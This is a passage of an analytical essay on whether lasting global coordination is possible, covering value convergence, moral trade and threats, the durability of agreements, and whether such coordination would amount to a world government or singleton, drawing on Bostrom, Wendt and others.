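Rising wealth had different effects in different places. Between 2000 and about 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Countries can move in the same direction and still end up further apart if some move faster, which helps to reconcile the divergence with an older finding from the same survey, cited by Forethought, that societies tend to move towards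 secular values and self-expression as they develop.

Neighbouring countries have become more alike, so values may be converging within regions while diverging between them. This could make agreements easier within regions and harder between them. But the survey questions are mostly about private life and provide little evidence of whether people would give up a competitive advantage. Governments that disagree about divorce can still ban the same chemical, as they did with CFCs. The World Values Survey's eighth wave, which runs from 2024 to 2026, should help show whether the divergence has stopped.

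### Similar values for the wrong reasons

Values can also become more alike when strong groups impose theirs on weak ones. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought also mentions the countries that gave up the slave trade under British pressure, and the long history of religious conversion by conquest. Most people today are glad that the slave trade ended, but the same methods can spread bad values, and a government that controls schools and the media might be able to make almost any doctrine universal.

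Competition could make preferences more alike without anyone intending it. Suppose a patient group starts with 1% of the world's wealth and saves enough for its wealth to grow by 5% a year, while everyone else's grows by 4%. After 500 years, the group would own more than half. Forethought considers this a possible route to an altruistic future, because people who care about future generations may save more. But a patient group might instead want to build monuments to itself. Digital minds could become alike much faster if the hardest-working versions replaced the rest.

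Agreement would be easy in such a world, because few people who disagreed would still have power. But people living before the change might have rejected that world, so it could still be an evolutionary future.

### Trading instead of agreeing

People don't need the same values to make a deal. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob hates litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer dropping litter, and both will think the world has improved. Philosophers call this moral trade. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) made an early case that groups competing for power may do better by compromising than by fighting for total control. If two groups each have a 50% chance of winning everything, each can expect half of what it wants by fighting. A compromise might give each 80% if they want different enough things.

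Forethought imagines one group that wants the Milky Way to be a pleasant society by ordinary standards, and a smaller group that wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The first group's wishes are easy to satisfy, so if it keeps the Milky Way and the second group takes the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want.

More similar values can make such trades harder. Two religious groups might agree that worship is the most important thing but disagree about which god to worship. Neither has much to offer the other, but either could make a good deal with an environmentalist who has no interest in temples. More similar preferences therefore help most when people want the same outcome, and may not help when they want the same resources for different ends.

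For a similar reason, an agreement about resources that nobody can use yet may be easier to reach now than later, if the parties can make it last. Today, people with modest personal needs might give up their claim to distant galaxies in return for security and comfort. Once they are rich enough to have those anyway, they may start to want galaxies too, like the actor in the earlier table whose cause came to dominate as its wealth grew.

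Trade could also encourage threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a large number of them unless he pays her. Bob loses whether he pays or not, and if he refuses, Alice may carry out the threat to make her next one more believable. Even rare threats could do enormous damage if suffering is easier to create than happiness. Suppose 99% of the world's resources produce one unit of good per unit spent, and the other 1% are used to carry out threats that do 100 units of harm per unit spent. The harm would slightly outweigh all the good.

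MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survived, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. He raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%, partly because of the possibility of moral trade. Both figures are rough personal judgements about an extremely uncertain subject. Forethought says that it has not studied threats closely and that little has been published about them, partly because people worry that discussing threats could make them more likely.

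Trade between value systems can't replace coordination, because a group that lost its galaxies to a faster competitor would have nothing left to trade. Forethought itself lists uncontrolled competition as something that could prevent a good future even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view. It expects advanced AI to make reliable contracts possible, but isn't sure that groups with different values would accept a legal system strong enough to prevent threats, or that such a system would be stable.

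## Whether coordination that lasts would itself be a world government

Even if an agreement held for fifty years, competition could still determine the future afterwards. To prevent an evolutionary future, restraint has to last through changes of regime, the arrival of new members, and technologies the founders did not foresee.

An agreement with a 1% chance of collapsing each century has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of lasting 10,000 years.

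| Chance of collapse per century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

Keeping the risk to even 1% would be remarkable. New START lasted 15 years. The old Swiss Confederacy, a league of cantons with no strong central government, lasted about 500 years, despite several civil wars, until France invaded in 1798. The same arithmetic applies to a world government. The first states appeared only about 5,000 years ago, so nobody knows whether any government can last 10,000 years.

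The table may be too pessimistic, because its figures are based on a known, constant risk. If the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero, the average is still 1%, but the chance of lasting 10,000 years rises to 57%. The parties might also rebuild an agreement after it collapsed. If collapses came 10,000 years apart and rebuilding took a century, the agreement would be in force about 99% of the time. But during a single gap, colonists could leave for distant stars, or edited minds could replace the people who wanted the agreement.

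Technology might lower the risk. Assadi points out that values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems that enforced rules would not have to die, could store complicated instructions without copying errors, and could return to an earlier version if their goals drifted. Leaders who stopped ageing could also stay in office indefinitely. A coalition, a world government or a tyrant could use these methods.

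Settling space would make either arrangement harder to maintain. If two colonies were 1,000 light years apart, one could not learn of the other's cheating for 1,000 years, and its response would take at least another 1,000 to arrive. In the repeated two-state game, the threat of a response 2,000 years later deters cheating only if the colonists discount the future by less than about 0.035% a year. A government on Earth would face the same delay, so it would probably have to send its enforcers with the settlers. Even then, Assadi notes, the problem would return whenever civilisations from different planets met.

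### When an agreement becomes a government

Better enforcement could make an agreement last longer, but enough of it might turn the agreement into a government. Assadi writes that global institutions now rely on fairly weak rewards and penalties, such as access to aid or markets, and that if they can ever enforce their decisions directly, they will have become a world government. Weak agreements fail, so if Assadi is right, an agreement strong enough to last may not be an alternative to a world government.

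Under Weber's definition of the state, other organisations may use force only as far as the state allows. Assadi applies this test to the United States under the Articles of Confederation (1781 to 1789) and finds it unclear whether the country was one state or many.

Congress had the sole legal authority to decide on war and peace, except in a few cases such as an invasion, and it could arrange courts to settle disputes between states. In 1782 one of these courts gave Pennsylvania a valley that Connecticut also claimed, and Connecticut's government accepted the decision. But Congress could not levy taxes, and the states paid well under half of what it requested. In June 1783 unpaid soldiers surrounded the building in Philadelphia where Congress met. Pennsylvania's leaders would not call out their militia, so Congress fled to New Jersey. Congress had no monopoly on force, so "many states"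 is the better answer.

The Articles of Confederation described the union as perpetual, but they lasted eight years. Any state could veto an amendment, and Rhode Island and then New York blocked attempts to let Congress tax imports.

The replacement was much stronger, but it may not have been a state in Weber's sense either. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *The Philadelphian system* (1995) that the American union of 1787 to 1861 had no monopoly of legitimate violence, while its members had too little autonomy to count as separate countries. He calls this order "negarchy", a middle ground between anarchy, where nobody has authority over the members, and hierarchy, where someone rules them. The states kept their own militias, and the federal army was small. When farmers in western Pennsylvania rebelled against a whiskey tax in 1794, President Washington had to rely on militiamen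 from four states to restore order.

Deudney's example shows that an arrangement can fall between the dilemma's two options, but it is weak evidence that such an arrangement can be stable. The members never settled who was sovereign. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, held that it was the people of each state, while Daniel Webster, a senator from Massachusetts, held that it was the nation as a whole. Eleven states eventually tried to leave, and the war to stop them killed about 700,000 people and ended the system. Deudney also acknowledges that the system arose partly because of its particular time and place.

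A treaty enforced by machines that no party can switch off is harder to classify. AI chips that block forbidden training runs are not a government, because they do not use violence and the parties keep their armies. Treaty bots that could defeat any army would come much closer to being one, since states could use force only where the bots allowed it, even if nobody commanded the bots. It might also be difficult to keep the bots' mandate narrow. To enforce even a single ban for 10,000 years, they would have to stop anyone from building a weapon that could destroy them, which might mean monitoring a large part of scientific research.

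### Coordination as a kind of singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as an arrangement in which a single decision-making agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world government, but it could also be a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers give one another preferential treatment.

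Suppose trading with the whole world is worth 100 to a state, following the code costs it 20, and followers trade only with each other. If followers make up a share *f* of the world, joining is worth 100*f* − 20 and staying out is worth 100(1 − *f*). Joining is the better choice once *f* exceeds 60%. Above that share, the code can spread without anyone conquering the rest, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules drew in countries that might have stayed out.

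Such a code would count as a singleton only if it led the whole world to act together towards common goals. A ban on one weapon would be too narrow, but coordination strong enough to stop every kind of dangerous competition, everywhere and permanently, might well qualify, even without a president or capital. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

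In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). He leaves open whether the urn also contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery would have been one. If the urn does contain a black ball, he argues, survival would probably require much stronger policing or global governance than exists now, and some technologies would require both.

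A weapon that rewarded whoever struck first would require a body able to ban it and inspect every state. A weapon that one person could make at home would be worse, because every state would have to monitor its own citizens almost perfectly. If each of the UN's 193 members were independently 99% likely to do this properly, the chance that all of them would do so would be only about 14%. A coalition could not let any state opt out, however good its reasons, so it would have to compel states that had never consented, as a government does.

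Bostrom's argument supports a power to settle the most dangerous disputes, not a general power to make states cooperate, so a coalition would not have to govern everything. He says that either a dominant superpower or powerful multilateral institutions could provide this power. He also doubts that the world can safely wait for a black ball to appear before it starts negotiating, since negotiations can take decades. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance. An evolutionary future is also a different danger from mass destruction, because some competitive practices spread slowly enough for an agreement to tolerate a few violators, as the Montreal Protocol did.

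### Whether mutual restraint must end in a world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that no arrangement short of a world state can be permanent. In his view, people and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and sometimes fight for it. As weapons make war more destructive, states gradually accept limits on violence and eventually promise to defend one another. Wendt argues that even mutual defence is unstable, because a member could leave and rearm. States could also withdraw their recognition of others at any time, so individuals and weaker states will keep demanding an authority that can enforce it. Wendt expects the great powers to resist, but he also expects the spread of destructive weapons to make resistance increasingly dangerous for them.

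The claim of inevitability is much stronger than the evidence for it. Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 now. If the number kept falling at the same average rate, it would take roughly another 2,000 years to reach one. Wendt guesses 100 to 200 years, though he says his argument doesn't depend on the date. The recent trend has also gone the other way, with UN membership rising from 51 in 1945 to 193 today. Wendt replies that people who have recently escaped an empire need recognition as a nation before they will accept a larger union. That is plausible, but it means that either a fall or a rise in the number of states would fit his theory.

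Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that human free will has power over almost everything except death. States that promise to defend each other could also fall back into rivalry repeatedly without ever forming a world state. Wendt expects the memory of terrible wars to discourage this, but the League of Nations failed within a generation of the First World War.

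Wendt's world state would be looser than its name suggests. It could keep national armies, leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, and do without a single leader. He says a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify. Deudney, in *Bounding Power*, argues that security now requires a "mutually restraining" form of world government. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, contrasts this with a "Weberian" school that considers an authoritative world state necessary to prevent nuclear war. The two systems might look fairly similar from day to day and differ mainly when a member wanted to leave with its weapons.

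### What difference the label makes

Who controls a system's means of enforcement matters more than whether people call it a government. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a global tyranny could stagnate without falling behind anyone. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one.

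Suppose one government has a 10% chance of becoming tyrannical in a given century. If five governments share control of enforcement, each with the same independent risk, and three must agree before it is used, the chance that tyrants gain control is less than 1%. But the chance that at least one of the five becomes a tyranny is 41%, and the others may have no right to interfere. Sharing control makes a worldwide tyranny less likely but does little for people who live under a local one.

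The calculation also depends on the risks being independent. They would not be if all five governments used the same AI system and someone corrupted it. Hanson, whom Assadi cites, has suggested that national elites are merging into a global elite that could eventually act like a world government without any formal change. A coalition whose leaders all thought alike would offer less protection than one of the same size whose leaders thought independently.

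Rulers can also coordinate against their own subjects. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia declared that they would act against revolutions in other European states, by force if necessary. Austrian troops crushed a constitutional government in Naples the following year. Britain refused to support the policy, which limited how far it could spread. A universal alliance of this kind would have no outsiders to oppose it. Surveillance technology for enforcing a weapons ban could also be used to find dissidents. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that it works only with the permission of several independent parties, but this would not help if they all wanted to misuse it.

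*Singleton*, an online essay, offers more hope that a tyranny would not last, because past dictatorships have often been unstable. But most of them had neighbours, and the essay raises the question of whether the communist governments of eastern Europe would have fallen if their people had had nowhere else to go. It also mentions Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who kept the country largely closed for more than two centuries. Their rule ended in 1868, fifteen years after American warships arrived to demand trade. Japan also had serious internal problems, so its case does not prove that an isolated regime would last for ever. But a world government could not face that kind of outside shock unless it met aliens or independent colonies.

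Outside competition also limits decay. Hanson argues that firms, software and legal systems deteriorate like aging organisms as they become more complicated and harder to change. Normally a healthier rival replaces them. A world government would have no rival, though it could let its regions experiment. Members of a coalition would still compete in everything the agreement allowed, so a badly run country could copy a better one, or lose people to it. But competition would also change the balance of power among members, and a country that had grown much stronger might no longer want to keep the agreement. The coalition's inspectors and courts could decay too, since nobody else would be doing their job.

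People could move between the members of a coalition, but the restraint would fail if they were free to move somewhere that allowed the forbidden practice. An agreement that must last permanently also cannot include a right to withdraw, like the one North Korea used to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A successful coalition would therefore be as hard to escape as a world government for people who object to the restraint itself.

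A lasting agreement between states might also be harder to correct than a world government. A government can repeal a bad law by an ordinary vote, while independent states may each insist on a veto, which can block even an amendment that nearly all of them want. A mistake in the instructions of machines that nobody could switch off would be even harder to correct. The founders could make the agreement expire unless the parties renewed it, but then it could collapse at each renewal. If the parties had to renew it every 50 years and each renewal had a 99% chance of success, the agreement would have only about a 13% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

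The same trade-off applies to the founders' values. In 1787 John Adams, later the second American president, predicted that America's new institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and thought it extremely important that they begin right. The Constitution written that year barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. The states' power to restrain one another helped protect slavery for decades after Congress banned the imports. Dispersing power therefore did not stop the founders from entrenching a terrible practice.

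AI enforcement could entrench values far more firmly. Under Assadi's definition, humanity has chosen its future if some group of people once decided the goals of the AIs that run the world, even if later generations hate the result. The danger is smaller when an agreement forbids a few practices and leaves the rest open. For example, a ban on editing digital minds to make them obedient would still let later generations decide how to live with those minds. A permanent plan for using every galaxy would leave them much less to decide, whether a world government imposed it or a hundred independent states agreed to it.
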